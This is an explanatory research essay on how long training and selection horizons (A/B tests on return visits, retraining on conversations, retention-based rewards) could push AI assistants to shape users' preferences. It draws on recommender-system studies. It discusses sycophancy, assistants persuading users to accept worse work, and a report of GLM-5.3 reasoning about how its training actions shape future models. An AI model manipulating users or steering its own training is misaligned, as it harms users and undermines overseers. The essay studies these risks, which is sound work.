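Companies often run an A/B test, trying a new version on a small share of users before deciding whether to release it. When a company compares versions by how much people use them over a week, as the developers of one social chatbot did, the test acts as an outer loop. A version then gets credit if it persuades Maya on Monday to come back on Friday.

OpenAI says the measures in its A/B tests include ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns", a term it does not define. It writes in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". OpenAI does not say in either place that return visits decide which version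 it releases.

According to The Decoder's summary of New York Times reporting, daily and weekly return rates became key measures of success for ChatGPT, and one candidate for the April 2025 GPT-4o update became the favourite in A/B tests because users returned more often. If this is right, consequences across sessions have already influenced the choice of a model. This would not show that the model had become better at changing users' tastes, since people return for many reasons, including good answers.

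Selection of this kind is usually much weaker than training itself, a point Carlsmith makes about outer loops in general. For example, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, while reinforcement learning adjusts a model after every batch of replies. However, OpenAI also tests many minor adjustments to training separately before combining them. If those tests also count return visits, they add opportunities to select for influence. In the unit tests, more frequent selection from larger populations produced more failures.

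A company that wanted to remove this incentive would have to leave return visits, renewals and weekly use out of its release decisions, and judge each version by what happens within a session or task. It could also adapt context swapping by switching users between versions from one session to the next. If version A persuaded Maya on Monday, version B might get the benefit on Wednesday, so neither would gain an advantage from persuading her. The poor result in the news simulation is a reason to test this switching before relying on it.

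Either change would also hide slow harm. A version that flatters people might do well in every session but lose users over a month, and the company would see this only if it followed the same people using the same version. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI announced that it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness, not just whether people liked an answer in the moment. That is a sensible response to sycophancy, but it lengthens the horizon of selection. One compromise is to use long-term measures only to reject harmful versions, not to pick the highest scorer. This would still apply some pressure across sessions, but a version would not be chosen for bringing people back more often.

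### Retraining on conversations that earlier versions shaped

Developers can also collect users' conversations and train the next version on them. Jin, Xu and colleagues (*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, 2025) did this with WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% of the users' messages asked for another attempt and gave some feedback, and the share was 83% after the fifth turn. In such messages, users explain what was wrong with a reply, which they can't do with a thumbs-down.

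They used the conversations in two ways. One method had a model rewrite each unsatisfactory reply based on the user's complaint, then trained the assistant to prefer the rewrite. The other summarised each user's past conversations in a short description, called a persona. The assistant wrote 64 replies to each request, and a reward model used the persona to pick the best and the worst as a training pair. The second method raised an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to a win rate of 77.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a public test of how well models follow instructions.

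Jin and colleagues trained on old records and replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones from Llama, so nobody in this experiment talked to a model and then used its retrained version. But they describe the long-term aim as an "evolving feedback loop" between a model and its users. In such a loop, the training conversations would come from people whom earlier versions had already influenced.

Suppose Monday's assistant persuades Maya to want short bulleted reports. Her persona then records this preference, and the next version of the assistant earns reward for satisfying it. This preserves the change, much as one of Carroll and colleagues' objectives would reward a system for keeping Bob a conspiracy theorist. But the persuasion itself earns no reward, because the reward model compares candidate replies to the same request and persona. All the candidates are judged against Maya's current preferences,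 and none gains from what she will want later.

Ratings pooled from many users could reward the persuasion. Suppose an assistant has spent months persuading some of its users, and is still doing so, and those users have become easier to please and rate everything highly. Persuasive replies would then be correlated with high ratings in the pooled data, and a reward model fitted to that data might attribute the effect of all the earlier replies to the latest one. Myopic Q-learning made the same error when it attributed the benefit of the previous move to cooperation.

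Comparing replies for the same user at the same moment avoids this error, because a rater who tends to be generous will be generous to both. To also avoid preserving the change, a developer would need a record of what people wanted before the assistant influenced them, such as personas fixed at an early date or ratings from people who had never used it. Both would go out of date, and an early persona would also leave out the changes of mind that Maya made for good reasons.

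Regular retraining also weakens Carlsmith's upper limit. A training run that ends on 1 July cannot respond to anything that happens in August. But if the developer retrains every month on new conversations, training has no fixed end, and one version can keep influencing the training of its successors for as long as the service runs.

### Reward models that forecast later use

In RLHF, the horizon also depends on what the reward model is trained to predict. If a developer trained it on records of which users were still active a month later, it would immediately reward persuasion likely to bring users back, even if every episode were one turn long. Pinterest has taken a related approach to recommendations, using short-term signals as a proxy for retention.

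Carlsmith describes the general case, in which a model acts and a supervisor predicts how many gold coins the action will eventually bring, then rewards the model immediately. If the prediction is perfect, training changes the model exactly as if the supervisor had waited to count the coins. But Carlsmith's definition of the incentivized episode excludes forecasts and covers only consequences that have actually happened. A developer could therefore correctly say that the incentivized episode lasts one turn, yet wrongly conclude that training gives the model no incentive to affect what happens next month. Carroll and colleagues' advice to look for the longest horizon in the measure handles this case better.

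No published experiment seems to have tested this route with an assistant, so its strength is unknown. It would depend largely on whether a reward model could predict from one reply how likely the user was to return, and on whether it relied on signs of influence or of good work.

A developer could train the reward model only on judgements about the session or task, and exclude data on retention, renewals and later use. The developer could then check whether the model's scores still predicted return visits among sessions of equal quality. If they did, the model might have accidentally learned a signal of later use.

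Developers could not remove forecasts completely, and would not want to, because someone who rates Maya's outline on Monday has to imagine the chapters she will write from it on Wednesday. A human rater can also notice that the assistant is talking Maya into a worse report and give it a lower rating. But a reward model fitted to return visits would reward anything that tended to come before a return, even if a person would disapprove.

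### Does short training produce a short-sighted assistant?

Closing all these routes would remove the pressure to influence later sessions, but the assistant might still have goals that extend to them. Carlsmith imagines training a model to collect as many gold coins as it can in ten minutes. The model might learn the goal of getting coins within ten minutes, or of getting as many as possible over all time. Both goals can earn the same reward in training, so the reward doesn't rule out the broader one. The model might even learn the broader goal more readily if it is simpler to represent. Carlsmith compares this with evolution, which has never selected people for their effects a trillion years away, although some people try to plan for such effects.

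AI safety researchers have disagreed about how much myopic training helps remove this incentive. Critics first object that if the assistant earns reward only for the present step, someone has to judge at that moment how the step will turn out. With myopic training, a supervisor of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, would have needed to understand the merit of every move, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning required only the result of each game. Similarly, someone would have to judge an email before the reply shows how good it was.

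The critics' more fundamental point is that myopic training can reward exactly the same behaviour as long-horizon training. Let M(s, a) be the supervisor's approval of action a in situation s, and let s′ be the situation that follows. Then a learner that adds up discounted rewards over time has the same best policy as one that maximises approval at each step, provided that its reward is

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′)

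where the maximum is over the actions a′ available next. This is the standard equation for the long-run value of an action, rearranged, with approval in place of value. For example, suppose that a supervisor gives Maya's assistant 0.8 for asking who the readers are, and would give at most 1 for the next reply. With γ = 0.9, the equivalent reward for asking is 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1. The question loses a little now and repays it later, and a learner with a long horizon should still ask it. Since a good forecast of the supervisor's approval requires thinking ahead in either case, myopic training gives no strong reason to expect a model that does not think ahead.

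Approval can also fail to prevent manipulation. The critics imagine an AI that writes a novel one paragraph at a time, so that no single paragraph is long enough to manipulate anyone. To judge the opening paragraph, the supervisor has to predict the rest of the book. If the planned book contains clever propaganda, an accurate prediction will contain it too, and it may persuade the supervisor to give the opening a higher score. A vaguer prediction would protect the supervisor but make it hard to reward plans that depend on details, such as a rocket design.

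Defenders of myopic training concede that it need not produce a model with only short-term concerns. They argue that it makes a supervisor's mistakes less likely to lead to disaster. A small error in a reward for outcomes can make a disastrous plan optimal, because the learner searches for whatever scores highest over a long period. A small error in approval is less likely to do so, since a person would have to approve of the steps along the way. In a well-known example of a flawed reward, an AI playing a boat-racing game learned to go round in circles collecting points. A person judging each move would not have approved of the circling.

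The critics answer that a person who watched the boat could also have given it a low reward. The two sides still disagree about how approval works. If a supervisor can approve of a step only by estimating its consequences, approval has most of the same faults as a reward for outcomes. The defenders think that people often judge actions in other ways, and that a supervisor with AI help could stay more capable than the model it trains. Their view seems more plausible when the supervisor is judging a report on flood defences than when it is judging a plan that no person could follow.

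A session cut-off avoids part of this dispute because the supervisor has to predict only what happens after the session. Maya's answer about her readers and the outline that follows both arrive before Monday's session ends, so training can reward the assistant's question for its actual results. But the argument about thinking ahead still applies in full. An assistant rewarded for finishing good work within a session needs to plan, and the reward doesn't train it to stop caring about what happens after the session ends.

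In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) reported for the safety organisation Apollo Research that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions in training will shape future models. A developer who relied on a session cut-off would therefore have to look for such reasoning during training, as well as check where the reward stops. A more direct check, based on the unit tests, is to offer the trained assistant a choice between doing slightly better work now and making the same user easier to please next time. An assistant with persistent memory would be a good subject, since it could also leave itself notes for the next session.

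## What happened when recommender systems were trained across sessions?

Recommender systems offer evidence from real users, because companies have trained them to bring people back over weeks or months. Their designers had good reason to lengthen the horizon, because a system that learns only from immediate clicks favours clickbait and tends to show people an increasingly narrow range of material. The damage builds up slowly. *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (Mladenov, Meshi et al., 2019) cites an earlier study in which the number and quality of advertisements gradually changed how readily people clicked on them, over months.

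Mazoure and colleagues split the monthly reward from a user, such as purchases from a shop, into three factors:

reward per month = reward per recommendation × recommendations per session × sessions per month

A system trained on immediate purchases raises the first factor, even if customers then leave sooner or visit less often.

### YouTube's horizon of several hours

In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) describe how YouTube used REINFORCE to pick candidate videos from a catalogue of millions. The reward for each recommendation was based on what the user did over the next 4 to 10 hours. This window could include a second visit on the same day, but not one the following week.

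In a live test, a new version of YouTube's recommender system raised watch time by 0.85%. The new version accounted for YouTube showing many videos at once, which stopped the system from putting nearly all its weight on a single best video. Both versions had the same reward, so the increase doesn't measure the value of a longer horizon.

An earlier test corrected a different problem, the system's tendency to favour videos that previous versions had often shown. Watch time did not change significantly, but people watched 0.53% more videos, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that users were enjoying themselves more. In the later test, people watched 0.16% fewer videos, which the paper also describes as an improvement because watch time rose. Neither figure shows whether people were glad of the time they spent.

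Other systems were trained only on outcomes within a session. Jain and colleagues (2019) tested one on YouTube that counted engagement only until the viewing session ended, and *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) builds on Chen's method with the same kind of limit. We can therefore learn little from these YouTube tests about training across sessions.

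### Spotify's horizon of sixty days

Spotify went much further, as Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2024) report in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*. Its existing system recommended the podcast that a user was most likely to play straight away. The new one also predicted on how many days the user would return to that podcast over the next two months:

score = chance of a first listen × (1 + expected days of later listening)

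Suppose that one podcast has a 10% chance of a first listen and one expected day of later listening, while another has a 5% chance and nine expected days. The old system picks the first podcast. The new system scores them 0.2 and 0.5 and picks the second. Both systems used the same forecast of the first listen, so comparing them isolates the effect of the longer horizon well.

In the first test, Spotify showed each user one recommendation in a banner on the home screen and tracked their listening for 60 days. For 37% of users, every version in the test chose the same podcast. Among the rest, the new system reduced first listens but raised the time spent on the recommended podcast by 81% and the number of days people played it by 32%. The 81% does not measure the change in total listening on Spotify.

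The second test lasted nine weeks and reordered a whole row of podcasts near the top of the home screen. In the eighth week, people with the new ordering spent 1.7% more time listening to podcasts overall. Over the first six weeks, listening to newly discovered podcasts rose by 6.2%. There was also a 5.4% rise in the number of people who found a podcast that they played on at least three days and for at least two hours in total. The gains took weeks to appear, so a short test would have missed much of them.

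Much of the extra listening may come from matching people with podcasts that suit them better. Spotify based its forecasts on people who had found podcasts in any way, including by searching, and the forecasts were almost perfectly accurate for people who found them through the banner. This suggests that people returned because the podcast suited them, however they found it. But Maystre and colleagues say their system works by helping people form listening habits, and a new habit is a change in what someone wants. They report how much people listened, but not whether people were glad of the habit.

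### Pinterest's search for early signs of a return

Pinterest, where people browse and save images, rewards behaviour within a session that predicts later visits. To find such behaviour, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues studied people who had used Pinterest on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks (*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, 2026). About 4% of them then used it on at least three days in each of the next two weeks.

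A model predicted this change from a single day's activity. Saving images and following chains of related images predicted more frequent use. Skimming many topics predicted less frequent use, after adjusting for how much each person had seen. Given one person who made the change and one who didn't, the model identified the one who did 65% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These are only correlations, and people who were about to use Pinterest more may have saved more images for that reason.

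The team turned these findings into three rewards and tested them on the home feed, using 1.5% of traffic for three to four weeks. The table shows the change in the number of sessions with a meaningful action, such as a search or a save.

| Reward | What it credits or penalises | Change in such sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper sessions | Credits downloads and screenshots later in the session | +0.36% |
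| Shallow viewing | Penalises images that people open and quickly abandon | +0.16% |
| New interests | Credits engagement with images unlike those the user already likes | +0.10% |

The reward for deeper sessions also raised Pinterest's weekly users by 0.1%. These effects are far smaller than Spotify's 81%, but they cover the whole service, so it is fairer to compare them with Spotify's 1.7%.

The first version of the penalty for shallow viewing applied to any image that a user closed within a second without doing anything useful afterwards. Overall results for the home feed improved, but longer measurement showed that people outside Pinterest's core of regular users were becoming less engaged and returning less. For these people, even a view of just over half a second often led to something useful. Wang and colleagues halved the limit for them, and a month-long test then showed gains for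 both groups. As in the experiments of Williams and colleagues, an average can evidently improve while a minority does worse.

Although these rewards stop within a session, Pinterest chose them because they predict use over the following weeks. Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a system's real horizon is the longest one in the measure. By that definition, Pinterest's horizon is weeks long. The reward for new interests also rewards preference shaping, since the system gets it for widening what people want, though many users would probably welcome that.

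### Why slow changes are hard to learn from

None of these companies trained a system directly on everything a user did over several months, and Mladenov and colleagues explain why that is difficult. A user's satisfaction changes slowly, and the system can't observe it directly. The system's choices may influence satisfaction over 10,000 to 100,000 steps, and the long-term effect of one recommendation is often tiny compared with the differences in immediate reward. Maystre and colleagues compare the problem to measuring how one unhealthy meal affects a person's lifelong health.

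Mladenov and colleagues give the example of a simulated user who receives either "chocolate", which is appealing but poor content, or "kale", which is better but less appealing. The user's satisfaction ranges from 0 to 1, and engagement averages 8 times satisfaction for chocolate and 2 times satisfaction for kale. Each serving of kale raises satisfaction a little, and each serving of chocolate lowers it.

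When satisfaction, s, is 0.5, chocolate earns 4 per step and kale earns 1. With the paper's settings, however, s eventually settles at about 0.08 if the system serves only chocolate, which then earns 0.6 per step. If the system serves only kale, s settles at about 0.92 and kale earns 1.8. The best policy serves kale when satisfaction is low, to raise it, and chocolate when it is high, to earn more. A longer horizon therefore reduces the amount of chocolate served but doesn't eliminate it.

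The long-run values of the two choices are close together, and a little noise in the estimate of satisfaction makes them almost impossible to tell apart. The proposed remedy, advantage amplification, makes the system commit to a choice. If it has to serve the same thing several times in a row, the advantage of the better choice adds up until it stands out from the noise. Commitment also stops the system from switching when it should, but the resulting loss is at most

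2kL / (1 − γ)

Here k is the number of steps for which the system must repeat its choice, and L is the most an action's long-run value can change in one step. If users change slowly, L is small and so is the loss. In the simulation, making the system repeat its choices nearly doubled the return at γ = 0.99. A more flexible version, which gives the system a small penalty for each switch, helped less.

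This difficulty gives some protection against preference shaping, because a learner that can't detect a reply's later effects can't learn to seek them. But the protection is weaker when companies compare choices that stay fixed for a long time, as they do when they select chatbots by return visits.

### How to count later sessions without a long training horizon

Mazoure and colleagues' method, Short Horizon Policy Improvement, adds a bonus for expected later sessions to ordinary session training. They illustrate it with a shop whose customers can visit up to five times a month and see two recommendations per visit. A system trained on immediate purchases finds two items that sell half the time and recommends only those, so customers never learn what else the shop has. A system trained on whole sessions makes a sale at every visit but gives customers little reason to come back for something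 different. With the bonus, the system sometimes recommends an item that a customer might want another day, even if this makes a sale today less likely.

The method first uses records from the existing recommender to estimate V(x), the future reward from a user in situation x if that recommender stayed in charge. It then scores each recommendation a by looking k steps ahead, which is far enough to reach the end of the session:

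A(x, a) = E[ r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + … + γ^(k−1)·r(t+k−1) + γ^k·V(x′) ] − V(x)

The rewards r come from the current session. V(x′), the forecast for the user's situation after those k steps, replaces the rewards from all later sessions. Subtracting V(x) shows whether the recommendation does better than the existing system would. If V is zero everywhere, this becomes ordinary session training, and if k is also 1, it becomes myopic training.

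In the shop example, k is only 3, although the goal covers a month. Shorter training problems need less data, and the method did better than myopic and session-based training on four tasks when user interaction was limited. One of the tasks was based on private real-world data. Mazoure and colleagues left using the method in a live service for later work.

The forecast assumes that the old recommender takes over again, so one round of training cannot find a plan that needs coordinated influence over many sessions. Spotify's system and the advertising system in *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2023) make the same kind of single improvement. Maystre and colleagues point out that repeated rounds would, in theory, eventually reach the best long-run policy, so this limit weakens each time a company retrains.

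Mazoure and colleagues also assume that users' preferences stay the same. If preferences do change, the bonus rewards any change that makes later sessions more profitable, whether the customer has discovered something useful or become easier to please.

Spotify's formula is narrower, crediting a recommendation only with later listening to the same podcast. Maystre and colleagues admit that a recommendation probably affects the rest of the user's listening too, but simplifications of this kind reduced the data they needed by a factor of up to 120,000 in one comparison. The formula also gives no credit for making listeners easier to please in general, which is how persuasion raises the return in Maya's case. For an assistant, the equivalent would be to credit Monday's outline only with later work on the same report, which is close to a task cut-off.

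### Better service or changed users?

Higher retention can mean that a system served its users better or only that it changed them. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated a case in which engagement rose because the users changed. The simulated users gradually developed tastes that made the content they expected more enjoyable. Users with certain tastes also chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement from them.

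The recommender trained over a long horizon shifted users' tastes away from where they started and concentrated them in one place. A myopic recommender did the same, but less strongly. With random recommendations, tastes stayed more varied and drifted in the opposite direction.

Because this was a simulation, the researchers could score the items people chose by tastes those people no longer had or had never developed.

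| Tastes used to score the chosen items | Myopic | Long horizon | Long horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's current tastes | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The tastes the user started with | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| The tastes the user would have had with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The longer horizon raised engagement by 31%, but judged by users' original tastes, the items they ended up choosing had slightly negative value. A real company's engagement figures would show only the first of these results.

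The system in the last column maximised the sum of all three scores:

r(current tastes) + ν₁·r(original tastes) + ν₂·r(tastes under random recommendations)

The weights ν₁ and ν₂ were both 1. The sum penalises changing people because an item that appeals only to the changed user scores badly on it. With the penalty, users' tastes stayed much closer to where they would otherwise have been. The paper describes the loss of engagement as slight, but engagement was 5.28, which is 30% below the system without the penalty and 8% below the myopic one.

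A company can't observe its users' tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from past choices, then trained recommenders on users simulated with that model. The three scores added up to 15.5 for the recommender with the penalty and 3.4 for the one without it. The model's own estimate for the recommender without the penalty was 7.2, more than twice the true total. Its estimates ranked the two recommenders correctly but greatly understated the gap between them.

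The designers of this simulation set it up so that long-horizon training would manipulate people, so it does not show how often real recommenders do. They say that nobody had yet measured the extent of the problem in practice. Their penalty can also discourage welcome changes. Pinterest's reward for new interests, for example, favours images that a user's original tastes would probably score low.

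People hid and reported fewer images after Pinterest corrected the penalty for shallow viewing, which is some evidence that it was serving them better. But people would also hide and report fewer images if their tastes had moved towards what they were seeing. A record of users' earlier tastes and a comparison group would help to separate the two explanations.

### How assistants differ from recommender systems

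A recommender has to choose from a catalogue. Spotify's banner test had at most 74 podcasts in each market, and the recommender in the 2022 simulation chose among six mixtures of content. An assistant can write something new for each user, including an argument that answers Maya's objection to a shorter report. Evidence from recommenders may therefore understate how much an assistant could influence people. But free text also makes slow influence harder to learn, because an assistant seldom gives two users exactly the same reply. Spotify could observe the behavior of many listeners who had tried the same podcast.

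Engagement is also a better measure of success for a podcast service than for an assistant. People open Spotify to listen, but Maya uses her assistant to finish a report, and a better assistant might need fewer sessions to do it. Rewarding return visits could even train an assistant to leave work unfinished. But developers can check some of an assistant's work without relying on the user's approval. For instance, they can run a program's tests, which the assistant can't pass by persuading the user.

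Assistants also have fewer interactions with each user. At twelve turns a week, Maya would take about 16 years to reach 10,000 turns. A developer would have to pool data from many users to learn about slow changes, as recommender companies do. But the estimate of 10,000 to 100,000 steps is high because a single recommendation usually has little effect. A conversation can have a larger effect, as Hackenburg and colleagues found with political opinions, so an assistant might need far fewer turns to change what someone wants.

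## What is lost when work with an assistant runs over many sessions?

If training doesn't count what happens to Maya after Monday, it doesn't reward persuading her on Monday, but it also doesn't reward anything else that helps her later. How much is lost depends on where tasks and sessions begin and end in real work, and their boundaries often differ.

*ThoughtTrace* (2026) sorts users' messages in real conversations with language models by how each relates to the work before it. It found that 57.0% extended or built on the current task, 25.2% opened a conversation and 12.5% made a completely new request. Since each conversation has one opening message, there was about one completely new request for every two conversations. A session can easily include two tasks, as Monday's did when Maya asked for help with an email.

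Tasks also continue from one session to the next. *π-Bench* (2026) tests assistants that work with one simulated user for 20 sessions. Each session has its own task, but only five of the 20 are largely independent. The rest form six groups of two or three, and the assistant needs information from one task in a group to complete another. *Momento* (2026) similarly tests assistants on reservations and orders that develop over separate sessions. Researchers wrote these tasks, so the tasks don't show how often real work continues across sessions in this way.

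### Five kinds of work

The table compares five kinds of work. Its entries are reasoned guesses, not measurements. "Influence" here means only influence that raises later scores without serving the user.

| Work | When collaboration pays | When influence could pay | What a task cut-off excludes | What a session cut-off excludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | Within minutes, though some mistakes appear only on the journey | At once, if the traveller settles for an easier booking | Later trips | The journey |
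| Essay | In the next draft, perhaps days later | From the next draft, if the writer accepts an argument that is easier to write up | Later essays, including any improvement in the writer | Drafts written in other sessions |
| Software project of three weeks | In the second and third weeks, when a sound design makes changes easy | Within days, if the user stops asking for thorough tests | Maintenance after delivery | Most of the benefit of a sound design |
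| Tutoring over a term | Weeks later, when the pupil can solve problems alone | In every later lesson, if the pupil comes to prefer being given answers | Later courses if the task is the term, or the exam if the task is one exercise | What the pupil remembers next week |
| Support with a health habit | After weeks or months | At every later check-in, if the user comes to accept a lower target | Nothing, unless someone sets an end date | Whether the user keeps the habit |

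For a travel booking, little is lost under either cut-off, because most of the benefit of a clarifying question arrives within one to three turns. The choice is harder for the software project. A session cut-off would ignore most of what makes a design good, while a task cut-off would give the assistant three weeks in which influencing the user could increase its reward. At twelve turns a day, those 15 working days contain 180 turns, and persuading Maya took only 17.

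In tutoring, the end of the horizon depends on what counts as the task. A pupil who asks for the answer to one exercise has a two-minute task, but the parent who pays for the lessons probably has the whole term in mind. If the developer ends the horizon at the exercise, the assistant scores well by giving the answer away.

Health support may have no end, and it can be unwelcome when it arrives. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) cites research on PITCH, an assistant that plans the day with its user each morning and reviews it each evening. Users accepted some of its suggestions, bargained over others and resisted the rest. A user who resists a suggestion to go for a run may rate it badly that morning, while any health benefit comes much later. The paper also cites a study of CareCall, which checks on people's health by conversation. Its long-term memory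 made it more familiar to people, and they told it more about their health. Knowing more about people helps an assistant support them, but it would also help an assistant that had been rewarded in training for influencing them.

Tutoring and health support are the hardest cases for the proposal, which needs a horizon long enough to reward collaboration but too short to reward influence on the user. In these cases, collaboration takes as long to earn reward as influence does. If a pupil's understanding takes ten weeks to show, and a taste for ready-made answers raises ratings from the second week, no such horizon exists. Users in both cases also want the assistant to change them in some way, so a developer can't treat every change as a fault.

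### A task can last for days

A task cut-off need not be short, because AI models can complete increasingly long tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks this with what it calls the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. This is different from a training horizon. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR's original results showed this length doubling every four months, and a new version adds tasks that would take people far longer. METR's own report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), describes the progress of public models as rapid but increasingly hard to measure.

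When a model is given a task that would take a skilled person three working days, or 24 hours, a reward that stops at the end of the task can still cover a great deal of planning. A three-week project is longer, at about 120 hours.

Measured time horizons are uncertain, though. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error in the human times, if it were as large as the differences between people, would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. With such an error, the true value of a measured 24-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 10 to 55 hours.

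METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are self-contained and well specified, whereas most real work draws on things like earlier conversations and familiarity with a project. It compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. A long time horizon therefore shows how much work can fit inside one task, but not how well a model works with the same person over several weeks.

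Someone also has to score the finished task. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. A flood report likewise needs a reader to judge it, and an assistant can influence that reader's opinion.

More hours of work also don't necessarily mean more turns of conversation. A model that works alone on a task for several days may exchange only a few messages with the user. Persuasion that slightly raises each later rating would then have few ratings to affect, however many steps the model takes on its own. By this reasoning, one long task with few messages gives gradual influence less opportunity than a week of chat. Having fewer messages doesn't prevent the model from overselling its work in the final one, because that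 can raise the rating on that same turn.

### A question that takes five sessions to pay

An invented illustration shows what a short horizon discourages. Suppose that the assistant asks Maya how she wants sources cited in everything she writes. Explaining this takes her 2 minutes. It saves her half a minute in this session and in each later one, because she no longer has to correct the citations. If the reward is the time she saves, the return over n sessions is

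0.5 × n − 2

Over one session, asking the question takes 1.5 minutes more than it saves. Over the three sessions of the flood report, the net loss is half a minute. Asking breaks even at four sessions and saves a net 3 minutes over ten. A cut-off at the end of the session or the report therefore discourages the assistant from asking, because it would score better by guessing and letting her correct it every time.

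Suppose instead that the assistant spends those 2 minutes persuading Maya that her documents don't need sources. She again saves half a minute in every session, this time because there are no citations to correct, so the return is still 0.5 × n − 2. Residents who want to check the council's figures are worse off, and Maya may be too when they complain, but the reward counts only her minutes.

Since the sums are identical, every horizon that rewards the question also rewards the persuasion. A cut-off separates actions by when their rewards arrive, regardless of whether they are legitimate, so it works well where bad influence is rewarded later than good collaboration. Here the persuasion is rewarded no later than the question. A developer who wants the question without the persuasion has to distinguish them in some other way, such as scoring the documents by what Maya wanted before the conversation.

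The loss is smaller than the example may suggest. A question that takes 20 seconds and saves 30 in the same session is still worth asking, so the cut-off discourages only questions that take more time than they save within one session. Users can also state their lasting preferences without being asked, and most preferences eventually change. If Maya's answer had a 10% chance of going out of date after each session, the expected saving over ten sessions would fall from 5 minutes to about 3.3, and the net gain from 3 minutes to about 1.3.

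Teaching people to use an assistant well also brings most of its benefits in later sessions, and the loss there could be larger. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024 in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*. Frequent users wrote more complex messages and appeared to complete more of their tasks, but they had done so from early on. Over the six months, individuals' messages became only 6% to 10% more complex, and their rate of completed tasks rose by at most 2%. The differences between frequent and occasional users were about ten times larger.

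Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that people may not discover better uses on their own and may need some prompting. But an assistant that spent five minutes showing Maya how to brief it properly would probably lose reward in that session and earn it back over the following month. Hicke and Tomlinson's results also suggest that ordinary use doesn't change people's habits much, but this is weak reassurance about influence. The study measured how people used Copilot, not what they wanted from it, and it doesn't show what would happen if training rewarded an assistant for changing its users.

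### Training a calendar assistant over a simulated year

*PEARL* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead rewarded an assistant for its results over many successive rounds. The assistant manages a calendar. In each round several meetings clash, and it must accept one and decline the others. It can't see the simulated user's priorities, such as putting deadlines first, and has to work them out from earlier rounds. One simulated year has 104 rounds, each comparable to a short session.

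Models without this training learned little over the year. GPT-5 chose wrongly 35% of the time when each round had five clashing meetings, and its error rate fell by only 9% between the first and last quarters of the year. A longer record of past rounds did not consistently improve the results of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B.

PEARL adds a set of written notes called the Strategy Hub, which is empty at the start of the year. Before each decision, the assistant can read the notes or update them. The reward for round t of N is

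r(t) = a·F + b·D + 0.5·(t/N)·K + 0.5·(1 − t/N)·M

F is 1 if the output has a valid format, and D is 1 if the assistant accepts the right meeting. K ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when the assistant ranks the right meeting closer to the top. M is 1 if the assistant makes valid use of the notes. The weights a and b stay fixed, but the weights on ranking and on using the notes change during the year. In round 26 of 104, using the notes has a weight of 0.375 and ranking has a weight of 0.125. By the last round, the weight on the notes has fallen to 0 and the weight on ranking has risen to 0.5. The assistant is rewarded more for keeping notes early in the year, when it knows little about the user, and more for acting on them later.

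Training maximises the discounted sum of these rewards over all the rounds. At each point in the year, it compares a run's reward from that point to the end with the same quantity in parallel runs. Training can therefore credit a useful note in round 5 for a correct decision in round 90.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and compared it with three other versions.

| Version | Wrong decisions over the year | Fall in error from first quarter to last |
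|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45% | None (a rise of 3%) |
| Original model with notes | 41% | 5% |
| Model trained on example decisions | 27% | 33% |
| PEARL | 12% | 76% |

Notes alone helped very little. Training on examples produced a better assistant, but it still learned slowly about each user. PEARL made fewer than half as many mistakes as the next-best version and kept improving. This is the best evidence here that training an assistant across successive rounds with one user improves it.

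Li and colleagues conclude that adapting to a user requires optimising over a long horizon. Their comparisons don't quite establish this, because no other version combined the notes and the same four rewards with a single-round horizon. Such a version would still earn reward for using its notes, since M rewards the assistant in the round where it uses them. It might write useless notes, or it might do nearly as well as PEARL. The difference between its performance and PEARL's would be the value of the long horizon.

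The simulated users also follow fixed rules, so the assistant can't change what they want and has no incentive to try. With a real user, the assistant's decisions would have to be judged against her own choices instead of hidden rules. The same return would then reward the assistant for making those choices easier to predict, perhaps by convincing Maya that the weekly team meeting always comes first. Li and colleagues acknowledge a related gap. Real people decline meetings because they are tired, stressed or not in the mood, and a calendar records none of this.

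### Preferences that go out of date

An assistant that works with someone for months also has to notice when its notes are wrong. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 4,245 multiple-choice questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversations. One user enjoys Socratic discussion, in which the assistant answers her questions with more questions. She then becomes a chief executive and wants direct advice, but never says so. When she later asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, the assistant has to choose the reply that suits her now. When a preference has changed, one of the five options fits the old preference.

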